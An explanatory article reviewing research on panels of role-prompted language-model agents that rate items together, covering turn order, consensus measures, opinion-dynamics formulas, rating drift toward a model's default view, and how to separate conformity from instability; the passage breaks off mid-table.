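# Consensus and rating drift among role-prompted language-model agents: how turn order and fixed roles shape the final judgement

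## How a panel of role-prompted agents rates an item

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given an essay, a marking guide and an instruction to mark the essay, it continues with a mark and some reasons. Researchers and companies now use models this way to judge essays, summaries, chatbot answers and medical risks. In a multi-agent panel, several agents score the same item. Each agent is an instance of a language model with its own instructions. The program running the panel copies the agents' scores and reasons into one another's input, and the agents then score again. The result is usually an average or a majority vote. Researchers classify most such panels as "multi-agent debate", even when no agent has a side to defend.

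The agents differ mainly in their instructions, and often all run on the same model. A role prompt, or persona, tells an agent who it is, such as a strict examiner or a cardiologist. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct set-ups. Of these set-ups, 81.5% included debates in which every agent ran on the same model, and 53.6% gave the agents different personas.

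### Why people build panels

Cost is the most obvious reason to use agents instead of human experts. In a Delphi study, the standard way to collect numerical estimates from experts, each expert makes an estimate alone, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months and that each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single ransomware model required fifty estimates from each expert, with uncertainty ranges and written reasons, followed by at least one more round. Lorenz and Fritz gave the same kind of task to five agents with expert personas, for cybersecurity risk and for the contribution of ice sheets to sea-level rise.

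In *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a panel of agents for patients with a tear in the aorta, an emergency that often leaves no time to convene a consultation. The surgeon, anesthesiologist and neurologist agents each post to a shared group chat, giving a probability of complications such as stroke or coma and their reasons for it.

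In that panel, the different roles may also direct attention to different parts of the case (anatomy, blood pressure during the operation, neurological signs), and the saved transcript gives a doctor something to check, unlike a bare probability. A third use is marking school essays. In *LLM Agents at the Roundtable*, Jang, Moon and colleagues (2025) generated teacher-like personas to suit each essay. Each persona wrote its own marking guide and scored the essay alone, and then a moderator set the final mark from a simulated discussion among them.

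### ChatEval

Much of this approach comes from *ChatEval*, a system from August 2023 (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). *ChatEval* replaced groups of human annotators with a team of model-based referees, each with a name and role: General Public, Critic, News Author, Psychologist and Scientist. They all used one template, which contained a question, two chatbots' answers, a request to score each answer from 1 to 10, and slots for the discussion so far and the role description. The Critic's description included the line "Your job is to question others judgment". In the default format, the referees spoke one by one in a set order. The program then took a majority vote or averaged the scores, without asking the referees to agree.

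On 80 open-ended questions, two GPT-3.5 referees with different roles matched the human verdict 60% of the time. Two referees with identical roles matched it 53.8% of the time, no better than a single model. In a separate test with three referees, agreement with the human verdict was 60% when they spoke in turn and 55% when they answered simultaneously. These gaps are five and four questions, on a model that is long obsolete. They explain why people adopted roles and turn-taking, but they are weak evidence that either one helps.

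### One essay, three agents

In this example, a panel of three agents marks the organisation of an essay on whether phones belong in classrooms, on a scale from 1 to 5. The essay and the marks are invented. The prompts below follow those in *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used panels of two agents to mark Korean essays.

Every agent receives the essay and the same rubric, which defines each mark. A 5 means almost no flaws, a 4 minor weaknesses, a 3 a mixture of strengths and weaknesses, a 2 major flaws, and a 1 that the essay barely meets the criterion. Each agent also has a different role prompt. Agent A, the strict examiner, must assume that the essay has flaws and give high marks only on clear evidence. Agent B, the lenient one, must give at least a 3 unless there is an obvious flaw. Agent C, the neutral one, must weigh strengths and weaknesses without leaning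 either way. Each agent must return a whole number and a short justification in a fixed format, so that the program can extract the mark.

Agent A goes first and reads only its instructions, the rubric and the essay. It returns a 2 because the essay has no conclusion and the third paragraph repeats the first. The program adds this reply to the material and sends everything to B. B would have returned a 4 on its own, but after reading A's score and its comment about the missing conclusion, B returns a 3. C receives the essay and both replies. It would also have returned a 4 on its own, but it returns a 3.

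Every agent has now had a turn, which completes one round. The instructions change for the next round. In the version by Song and colleagues, an agent must first review its own previous score, accept only the other side's points that it can verify in the essay, and keep its score if the other assessment is not persuasive. A now has three replies to read, including its own, and raises its score to 3. B and C keep their scores. The average is 3.0, and a majority vote would also give 3.

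A private rating is the score an agent gives before it sees any other agent's view. In this example, the private ratings were 2, 4 and 4. A public rating is a score stated in the discussion, where later agents can read it. The public ratings were 2, 3 and 3 in round one, then 3, 3 and 3. The level is the panel's average rating, which fell from 3.33 in private to 3.0 at the end. The gap is the distance between agents' ratings. Measured between the highest and lowest ratings, it shrank from 2 to 0. Rating drift is a change in the level, the gap, or both.

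The transcript shows only part of this. The first-round public ratings have a gap of 1 because B and C had already changed their ratings before they spoke. Recovering their private ratings requires giving the essay to B and C separately, without the transcript. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, do the equivalent for multiple-choice questions, using each model's standalone answer as its position before the debate.

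A score that no other agent will read can still be influenced by the other agents. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), three small models rated conference papers from 1 to 10 alone, discussed them in a chat, and then rated them alone again. Each model had the whole conversation in its input when it gave the last rating, so that rating reflects any influence that remains from the discussion.

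Designers define consensus in different ways, but none of the three definitions here depends on whether the agreed number is right. Li and colleagues define it as a range of at most 0.1 between the agents' probabilities. The discussion ends when the panel reaches that range or after 17 rounds, and the program then reports the average. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) requires agreement to hold over two consecutive rounds. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, sets no threshold and instead measures how much of the initial disagreement has gone, calculated as one minus the final variance of the agents' forecasts divided by their variance in the first round, with negative results set to zero. The phone essay scores 1 on that measure, the maximum.

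### Who speaks when, and who sees what

Someone has to choose the order in which the agents on a panel speak. Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), who simulated auctions and bail hearings with language models in *Automated Social Science*, explain that models generate text in sequence, so one agent must finish before another can respond. Their program offers six kinds of turn-taking and has a model pick one to fit the scene. If each agent speaks once, the number of possible orders grows quickly, from six for three agents (3 × 2 × 1) to 24 for four and 120 for five.

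In some designs, the agents' functions determine their order. The essay-scoring system in *From Diagnosis to Redesign* (2026) passes each essay through four agents that handle parts of its argument, such as the claim and the grounds, and then to a judge agent that sets the score. Each agent receives the essay, the rubric and the full transcript so far. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues instead draw a new random order every round. In the studies that Motger and colleagues reviewed, researchers rarely varied the order to test its effect.

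In a sequential protocol, agents speak one after another, and each reads what the earlier ones said in that round. In a simultaneous protocol, all agents answer from the same information and see one another's answers only when the next round starts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran both protocols on the same 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas. In the sequential one, the third model to answer sees two verdicts from the current round.

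Agents respond "simultaneously" when none of them sees another's response before finishing its own. In the strategic games of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the program calls the two agents one after the other but withholds the first message until both have finished writing. The same method works for ratings.

For the phone essay, each agent would receive the following text under the two protocols, in addition to the essay, the rubric and its role prompt. A1 is A's reply in round one, B2 is B's reply in round two, and so on.

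| Turn | Sequential protocol | Simultaneous protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, agent A | nothing | nothing |
| Round 1, agent B | A1 | nothing |
| Round 1, agent C | A1, B1 | nothing |
| Round 2, agent A | A1, B1, C1 | A1, B1, C1 |
| Round 2, agent B | A1, B1, C1, A2 | A1, B1, C1 |
| Round 2, agent C | A1, B1, C1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, C1 |

The simultaneous column gives three private ratings in round one without extra computation. The sequential column gives only one, but B and C can respond to A immediately instead of waiting a round.

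Both formats are common. Motger and colleagues classed 42.4% of their 151 set-ups as sequential, 47.0% as simultaneous and 8.0% as hybrids that alternate between the two. Set-ups also differ in what they pass on. Most (86.1%) pass on messages word for word, but Lorenz and Fritz follow the Delphi tradition, and their agents see only a mediator's summary, which gives statistics of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The summary does not name who held which view, so an agent cannot defer to a particular expert.

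### Comparing a panel with a reference

Researchers assess a panel's score by comparing it with a reference rating from outside the panel. Song and colleagues use the average of two trained human markers' scores for the essays in their study. Such references are uncertain. In the ChatEval data, the reference was the majority vote of three human annotators, and individual annotators matched it only 71.7% of the time on average.

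Studies in this literature repeatedly use two measures of accuracy, which can give conflicting results. Suppose human markers gave three essays scores of 2, 3 and 4. A harsh panel gives them 1, 2 and 3, while a muddled panel gives them 3, 2 and 4.

Root mean square error (RMSE) measures how far a panel's ratings are from the reference. It is the square root of the average squared error across the essays, so lower is better. The harsh panel is off by one point on every essay, so its squared errors are 1, 1 and 1, and its RMSE is 1. The muddled panel is off by one point on two essays and exact on the third. Its squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67, so its RMSE is 0.82, better than the harsh panel's.

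Spearman correlation measures whether the panel puts the items in the right order, regardless of how far its scores are from the reference scores. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly right). With no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each item's reference rank and its panel rank, and *n* is the number of items. On this measure, the harsh panel does better than the muddled one. The harsh panel ranks every essay correctly, so *D* is 0 and the correlation is 1. The muddled panel swaps the bottom two, so *D* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5.

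| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | RMSE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Harsh panel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Muddled panel | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

Which measure matters depends on how the ratings will be used. A panel that marks every essay one point too low can fail essays that should pass, but it can still identify the best one. Adding a point to every mark corrects this error, though no such adjustment fixes a panel that ranks the essays wrongly. Strict and lenient role prompts can lower or raise a whole panel's marks, so a study that reports only one of the two measures may miss part of their effect.

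### The loss of independence

The usual reason for asking several raters assumes that their errors are independent. If three raters make unrelated errors of typical size 1, some of the errors cancel, and the average has a typical error of about 0.58. Much less cancels if the errors tend to go together. A panel of *n* raters whose errors have correlation *c* is as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent raters, so three raters with a correlation of 0.8 are only as informative as about 1.15 independent ones.

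In a sequential panel, only the first reply is independent. Xu and colleagues ran debates in which three agents each spoke four times, so eleven of the twelve replies came from an agent that already had an earlier answer in its input. They also found that an agent has disproportionate influence on the final answer when it speaks first. In the phone essay, all three markers ended on a 3, but two of them would have given a 4 if asked alone. After the first turn, agreement between the agents is partly a product of the procedure, so counting how many agree overstates the evidence.

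Simultaneous first ratings avoid this problem, but when one model plays all the roles, its blind spots are likely to appear in each of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own panel, describing its specialists as different perspectives rather than truly independent sources of information.

Dependence need not make the final score worse. B may have moved from 4 to 3 because the conclusion really was missing, and a marker should change its score when it learns of a flaw it had overlooked. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues ran chats that mixed models from three companies. They found that the agreed ratings were closer to the human verdicts on the papers than the averages of the same models' opening ratings were. They could compare the two only because they had collected the opening ratings before the chat began.

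## Rating drift: how far the scores move, and toward what

In the phone-essay example, the gap closed and the level fell, but either can happen without the other. If all three agents had settled on their private average of 3.33, the gap would have closed while the level stayed the same. If each had dropped a point, from 2, 4 and 4 to 1, 3 and 3, the level would have fallen while the gap stayed at 2.

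"The agents converged" can mean that they moved toward one another or that they moved toward a particular score. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured both. They put Americans into 697 groups of four, gave each group a contested statement such as "Euthanasia can be justified", and asked everyone to rate their agreement privately from 1 to 6, before and after a series of chats. They then simulated groups with agents, each of which received one participant's demographic profile, opening rating and reasons. In a sample of 39 groups, the average human rating fell by 0.36 points, while the average distance between two members of a group rose by only 0.02. In the simulated groups, which ran on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the average rating rose by 0.14 and the distance shrank by 0.44, so the agents mostly moved toward one another.

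Both movements differ from "problem drift", Becker and colleagues' (2025) term for a discussion wandering off its task. A panel can stick to the rubric throughout and still end with a score one point lower than it began with. In the *DEBATE* simulations, the share of agents' posts that were on topic fell by only about three percentage points between the first and last rounds, so wandering off topic does not explain the shrinking gap.

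### Three formulas for a changing rating

Researchers describe these movements with formulas, two of which predate language models by decades. In the simplest, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent moves part of the way toward the average of the agents it reads:

new rating = *x* + *a*(*m* − *x*)

Here *x* is the agent's current rating, *m* is the average rating of the agents it reads, and *a* is the group pull, a number between 0 and 1. If two agents rate an item 8 and 6 and the group pull is 0.3, the first moves to 7.4 and the second to 6.6. The gap falls from 2 to 0.8, and the mean stays at 7. Each further round multiplies the gap by 0.4, so both ratings approach 7. In a larger group with unequal weights, the agents settle on a weighted average of the opening ratings, in which the most influential agents count most.

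Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a tie to the agent's own first rating, *f*:

new rating = *x* + *a*(*m* − *x*) + *b*(*f* − *x*)

With *b* at 0.1, the first round is the same as before, because both agents are still at their first ratings. After that, the tie to those ratings keeps them from fully agreeing. They settle at about 7.14 and 6.86, and the mean is still 7.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, replaced the first rating with a number that appears nowhere in the transcript, a hidden leaning *h*:

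new rating = *x* + *a*(*m* − *x*) + *b*(*h* − *x*)

They call *h* an anchor, although anchoring usually means the pull of a number already stated. Suppose *h* is 4 for both agents. The first agent moves from 8 to 8 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 7.0, and the second from 6 to 6 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 6.4. The gap falls from 2 to 0.6, and this time the mean also falls, from 7 to 6.7. The table shows both agents' scores over ten rounds.

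| After round | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden leaning of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 and 6.00 | 8.00 and 6.00 | 8.00 and 6.00 |
| 1 | 7.40 and 6.60 | 7.40 and 6.60 | 7.00 and 6.40 |
| 2 | 7.16 and 6.84 | 7.22 and 6.78 | 6.52 and 6.34 |
| 4 | 7.03 and 6.97 | 7.15 and 6.85 | 5.98 and 5.96 |
| 10 | 7.00 and 7.00 | 7.14 and 6.86 | 5.05 and 5.05 |

By round four, both agents with a hidden leaning give ratings below 6, the lowest rating either gave at the start. The other two formulas cannot produce this result, because they only average ratings the agents have already given. The agents also agree long before their ratings stop falling. After four rounds their ratings differ by 0.02, and most stopping rules would end the discussion there, but the mean would still fall by almost two points if it continued.

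### How well the formulas fit real discussions

Pokharel and Dantu compared all three formulas on 90 discussions of medical cases. In each discussion, three agents without personas read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for possible diseases. Over five more rounds, each agent read its own last answer and one neighbour's, then updated its probabilities. Each formula was scored by *R*², which here measures how much of the variation in round-to-round changes it accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change.

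On the discussions used to fit it, the hidden-anchor formula scored between 0.61 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.30 to 0.37 for Friedkin–Johnsen and 0.12 to 0.30 for DeGroot. The hidden-anchor formula was bound to fit better because it has more adjustable parameters. A harder test fitted each formula on two runs of a case and used it to predict a third.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
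|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Only Llama shows clear signs of a hidden anchor. In 77% of its runs, some agent's probability for the correct disease rose at least 0.10 above every agent's opening value, compared with about a quarter of runs for the other two models. In one Llama run, the probability climbed from 0.60 to 0.93. None of the formulas predicts the other two models well.

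Another possible explanation, even for Llama, is that the agents treated agreement as independent evidence. Two doctors who each reach 60% confidence from separate tests should be more confident once they compare notes, but Llama's agents had all read the same symptoms. Pokharel and Dantu cannot rule this explanation out because they inferred the anchor from the agents' stated probabilities and did not look for it inside the model.

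The Friedkin–Johnsen formula does better in two other studies, with caveats. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, found that it largely described the dialogues of every model they tried except Mistral Large. But their prompt for those runs told the agents their initial beliefs and let them take these into account, so the instructions may have produced part of the fit. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, fitted the formula to the early rounds of ten-round discussions and used it to forecast the later ones. The forecasts captured a substantial part of the later movement, but the strength of the pulls seemed to change as the discussion went on.

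The newest comparison suggests that no single formula covers all models. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had ten agents with one-sentence personas discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent answered six questions, which the researchers combined into a score from −1 (against subsidies) to 1 (for them). The Friedkin–Johnsen formula fitted best for gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5. The best formula for gemini-3.7-flash had a common pull toward −0.29, which is close to the idea of a shared hidden leaning, and the best one for claude-sonnet-5 had a pull toward the extremes. When the subject changed to a four-day working week, the best formula for these two models changed.

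### The panel as a mixture of experts

If agents follow the Friedkin–Johnsen model, their final answer is a weighted average of their opening answers. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found that the weights varied widely between questions. They ran panels of five agents on multiple-choice questions, using GPT-5.4 Mini and two Qwen2.5 models, and fitted the formula to each discussion. The fit was close, with a mean squared error of 0.002 on the agents' probabilities, but fitting every question separately makes a close fit easier to get.

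A mixture of experts is a machine-learning system that shifts weight among several predictors depending on the input. With the agents that opened with 8 and 6, the panel ends at 7.8 if the first agent has a weight of 0.9 on this item, and at 6.4 if it has a weight of 0.2. A fixed average would give 7 in both cases.

Rating drift can make a panel better or worse than its members. A panel gains when different agents do best on different questions and when it averages answers that differ, but it loses when it gives weight to agents that are wrong. Bause and colleagues proved that a panel beats its best single member when the two gains together outweigh the loss. In their experiments, the weight went mainly to agents that were more confident than the others, which helps only if more confident agents are more likely to be right.

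On this account, a panel's score always stays within the range of its opening scores, so if every agent starts too low, no set of weights can produce the right score.

### Where the scores end up

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, written for the 2026 ICASSP signal-processing conference, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues found that DeGroot's formula predicted how fast the gap between agents would close but failed to predict where the group would end up. They connected 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a network and told each one to start out for, neutral towards or against a topic such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work. The agents exchanged messages for 80 rounds. A separate model scored how favourable each message was, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

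The speed of convergence depends on how much weight each agent gives to each of the others. In the two-agent example, the gap shrinks to 0.4 of its size each round. In a network, the corresponding factor is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, which is lower when agents are better connected. If the factor is *r*, the gap halves every ln 2 / (−ln *r*) rounds, or about every 0.76 rounds when *r* is 0.4. The halving times in the experiments closely matched this formula.

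The formula's predictions did not match the final opinions, with a root-mean-square error of 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale. When Yazici and colleagues sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the formula picked the right category 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would. This test is less decisive than it seems, because with 20 agents and random starting positions, the opening average was usually near the middle, so the formula predicted something close to neutral almost every time.

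A better test is to start with most of the group on one side, as 150 further runs on bitcoin and veganism did. Groups that started mostly against bitcoin tended to stay against it, but groups that started mostly in favour could end up against it. On veganism the bias was in the opposite direction, towards being in favour. The final opinion depended much more on the topic than on the agents' starting opinions.

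It also depends on the model. Cisneros-Velarde (2025), in *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, gave 18 agents a choice between full, partial and no funding for something called only "Thing A". The agents had no personas and met in random pairs for 90 rounds. When 16 of the 18 started in favour of full funding, this is where they finished, averaged over 20 runs:

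| Model | Full | Partial | None or unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 4% | 96% |

Llama's agents looked for a midpoint whenever they disagreed, while Mistral's mostly stopped naming any amount. Reminding agents of their past opinions weakened the effect, and 28% of Llama's agents with these reminders ended in favour of full funding. When "Thing A" was replaced with "destructive bombs", 83% of Llama's agents without reminders ended in favour of no funding.

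Some of the pull may come from the answer scale. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had agents discuss whether a boat is still the same boat, a version of an old philosophical puzzle. The agents converged on "agree" both when the statement was that the boat is the same and when it was that the boat is not the same. A tendency to agree can explain both results, which a preference for one side of the puzzle cannot. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues guarded against this by wording three of their six questions in favour of subsidies and three against, so that an agent that agrees with everything scores 0.

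### Evidence that the pull comes from the model

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to trace drift to the underlying model. They had agents with Republican and Democratic life stories debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after every round. The program kept these ratings out of the conversation, so agents could not copy each other's ratings or try to stay consistent with their own earlier ones.

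Some debates included a third agent whose entire role prompt was "You are an American". Its ratings stayed about the same, and the researchers took them as the model's default view. The partisans' ratings drifted toward this default. On three of the topics it was close to the Democratic position, so the Republicans moved most. On immigration it was between the two positions, and both sides converged toward the middle. The partisans drifted in the same direction when the third agent was absent, so they were not simply following it.

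They then trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers written by an agent with a Republican persona and reran the debates with the original role prompts. The agents' ratings moved in the Republican direction on both plotted topics, climate change and immigration. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect. The models are old, but the experiment is still valuable because it changed the model's political leaning without changing the personas.

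Agents can drift toward a default view without discussion. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, used claims with a known answer. Their agents moved toward the truth whatever the starting mix of opinions, and they also tended to do so when the researchers repeatedly asked for their opinions without letting them interact.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran the same kind of control on newer models. Their agents answered the questionnaire for 20 rounds and could see their own earlier answers but nobody else's. The gap, measured as a standard deviation, started at 0.47. The results below are for personas with a clear view but no firm commitment, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical.

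| Model | Final gap, alone | Final gap, with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| claude-opus-5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The claude-opus-5 agents' ratings converged as closely without discussion as with it, so looking only at the results with discussion would have wrongly suggested that discussion caused the convergence. Discussion did matter for gpt-4.1, because those agents' ratings moved apart without it.

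This changed when the prompts gave agents stronger personas, describing them as committed campaigners. Left alone, every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side. In discussion, only 60% of the claude-opus-5 agents did, compared with all of the gpt-4.1 and gemini-3.7-flash agents. So agents do not always move to their model's default view, and in some models they abandon a strong persona only when they talk with other agents.

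Findings differ on whether agents keep drifting once they agree. If a hidden leaning pulls on every agent in every round, a panel should keep drifting after its agents agree. Pairs of Republican agents in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues became more moderate, although they started on the same side. But in the funding experiment by Cisneros-Velarde, two agents that wanted the same funding left it unchanged, sometimes giving their agreement as the reason. Agreement may therefore stop the drift in some set-ups, which the hidden-anchor formula cannot represent.

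### Compared with people, and with longer debates

People also influence one another, so some convergence is normal, but the agents in *DEBATE* converged far more. Across the test groups, the standard deviation of private ratings fell by 0.10 for people, 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.48 for Mistral-7B and 0.58 for Qwen3.5-4B. These are small models, and comparing them with people tests how realistic their behaviour is, not how good their judgement is. A panel of markers might be right to agree more than four strangers discussing euthanasia.

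When Chuang and colleagues removed each agent's opening opinion and first post from its input, the private spread for GPT-4o mini fell by 0.59, compared with 0.32 when that text was included. Agents seem to stay close to their first rating partly because they can still read it. After the researchers trained Llama on real participants' messages, its spread fell by only 0.06, slightly less than for people, so training can change how heavily agents converge.

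Longer debates bring agents slightly closer. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), an "evidence-driven analyst" and a "values-focused ethicist", both running on Llama-3.2-3B, debated 362 topics. The similarity of their final statements averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, on a measure where 1 is the closest match in meaning. The difference is about a seventh of the standard deviation between debates. The measure compares content, so two statements about the same topic can score as similar even when they take opposite sides. The result is weak evidence about ratings, but it fits with the debates of Taubenfeld and colleagues, where the largest changes came in the first round.

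### When every persona runs on one model

Personas that run on the same model may share its bias as well as its blind spots. Averaging their ratings does not remove a shared bias, and discussion can strengthen its effect, as in the example where two agents started at 8 and 6 and were moving toward 4.

Agreement between the agents makes this drift hard to notice. Suppose the two agents run on different models, one with a leaning of 4 and the other with a leaning of 9. With the same pulls as before, they settle at about 6.1 and 6.9. Both numbers may be wrong, but the gap between them shows that the agents still disagree. Two agents that share a leaning of 4 end in perfect agreement, so there is no gap to signal that their score may be wrong.

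The damage depends on whether the model leans toward the same score for every item. If it pulls all essays toward a 4, their order stays the same but the differences shrink. Two essays with panel averages of 7 and 5 would score about 5.0 and 4.3 after ten rounds, and after twenty both would round to 4. If the leaning varies with the subject, as it did for bitcoin and veganism, a weaker essay can end up with a higher score than a better one.

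A shared leaning can also be correct, as it was for the factual claims in the study by Chuang, Goyal and colleagues. None of these experiments had agents mark work against a rubric. Because a rubric defines each score, it may leave less room for a default view than a question about subsidies does.

A designer can test whether panels lean toward a particular score by telling one panel to start low and another to start high on the same essay. If both finish at 4, the opening ratings hardly mattered. The essay may deserve a 4, though, so the designer also needs to repeat the test with essays that human markers have scored very differently. If those also finish near 4, the score is coming from the model rather than the essay.

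## Why an agent changes its rating after reading others

Suppose an agent rates an essay 4 out of 10. It then reads another agent's message, "7, because the evidence is strong", and changes its rating to 7. This change has four possible causes, so it doesn't by itself show that the argument persuaded the agent.

An agent that raises its rating to 7 after reading another agent's 7 may have done so for any of four reasons. The first is instability: the agent might have changed its rating if it had simply been asked again, through either random variation or a consistent underlying bias. The second is anchoring, where the rating moves toward 7 just because that number was in the agent's input. The third is conformity, where the agent adopts the 7 because another agent held it. The fourth is persuasion, where the agent checks the evidence again and finds it better than it had first judged.

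These causes are easier to separate in language models than in people, because a program can return an agent to the moment before it read the message and show it something else. The table illustrates this with the essay. Its ratings are invented, and each represents an average over many runs that all start from a rating of 4.

| What the agent reads | Average new rating | Increase | Likely cause |
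|---|---|---|---|
| "Please rate the essay again." | 4.3 | 0.3 | Instability |
| The same, plus "A random number generator produced a 7." | 4.8 | 0.5 | Anchoring |
| The same, but with "Another agent gave it a 7." | 5.9 | 1.1 | Conformity |
| The same, plus "because the evidence is strong" | 6.2 | 0.3 | Persuasion, perhaps |

The entry in the last row is "perhaps" because the message doesn't name any evidence. Repeating the last two rows with the evidence removed from the essay would be a further test. An agent that checks the claim should then reject it. If the sentence still adds 0.3 to the rating, the agent is responding to the presence of a reason rather than its content.

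Even this procedure can only divide the average change among its causes. It can't explain an individual change from 4 to 7, since the agent might reach 7 in a few runs just from being asked again. The division also depends on the order of the steps, because a good argument might have moved the agent just as far without the number.

Psychologists distinguish between going along with a group to avoid conflict (normative conformity) and doing so because the others may know better (informational conformity). An agent that reads "Another agent gave it a 7" could change its rating for either reason. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies this distinction to six models and points out that much of the earlier research tested only informational conformity.

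### How many answers change on re-asking

The most careful test of instability is in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Five GPT-4o agents with identical prompts answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics. The agents disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these had missing records, which left 1,040 questions, or 5,200 agent-question pairs.

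Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer. In the self-reflection condition, it reconsidered without any information about the others. In the stance-only condition, it saw the other four agents' answers. In the full-reasoning condition, it saw their answers and reasoning.

Hao and colleagues count a change as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer under self-reflection but switched to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition.

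| What the agent did | Pairs | Share of all 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer under self-reflection | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5% |
| Adopted a peer's answer only when it saw the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |

The paper reports a strict-conformity rate of 29.3% among the 3,277 pairs that were stable when re-asked. This rate excludes agents that changed their answers under self-reflection. None of these figures covers the questions on which all five agents agreed from the start, which were almost four-fifths of the total.

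Without the re-asking control, all 2,436 answers that agents changed in the stance-only condition might have looked like peer influence. In 1,342 of these cases (55.1%), the same agent had also changed its answer when re-asked under self-reflection, though not always to the same one. Another 960 (39.4%) were strict conformity, and in the remaining 134 the agent moved to an answer that no peer had given.

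The strict definition can still produce false positives and false negatives. An agent whose answer is unstable may keep it by chance in the single self-reflection call and then change it by chance in the next call, which counts as conformity if the new answer matches a peer's. The definition also excludes agents that change their answer when re-asked, though they might have followed their peers too.

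The wording of the request also affects how often an agent changes its answer, since asking it to "reconsider" suggests that something is wrong. On 198 hard science questions, agents changed 16.7% of their answers when asked to reconsider but only 8.8% when asked to answer again.

Among other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents changed 11.9% of their answers under self-reflection on their own disagreement questions, while Qwen3-Plus agents changed 74.1%. The Qwen3-Plus agents changed only 47.8% when they saw their peers' answers, so subtracting the self-reflection rate from this one would give a negative peer influence. Seeing those answers may have made the agents less likely to change their own. The increases in the essay example could also become negative after the same subtraction.

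Following peers did little to improve the group's final answer. In the 960 cases of strict conformity, agents corrected an error 349 times, replaced a right answer with a wrong one 295 times, and switched from one wrong answer to another 316 times. The majority vote was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions after self-reflection and on the same share after full reasoning, which used 57% more text.

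Discouraging conformity didn't detectably improve accuracy either. Hao and colleagues took the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told them to think independently. These agents then adopted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

These results come from one round of multiple-choice questions. The control is probably even more important for ratings, because an agent whose score varies between 6 and 7 will often change it without any influence from other agents.

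### Whether the argument matters

Among the 487 agents that changed their answer only after seeing the reasoning, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. A bad argument can therefore persuade an agent to abandon a correct answer.

Hao and colleagues tested which part of a message persuades by having one peer offer a wrong answer in four forms. The table shows the share of 500 cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

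| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| With general text that does not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
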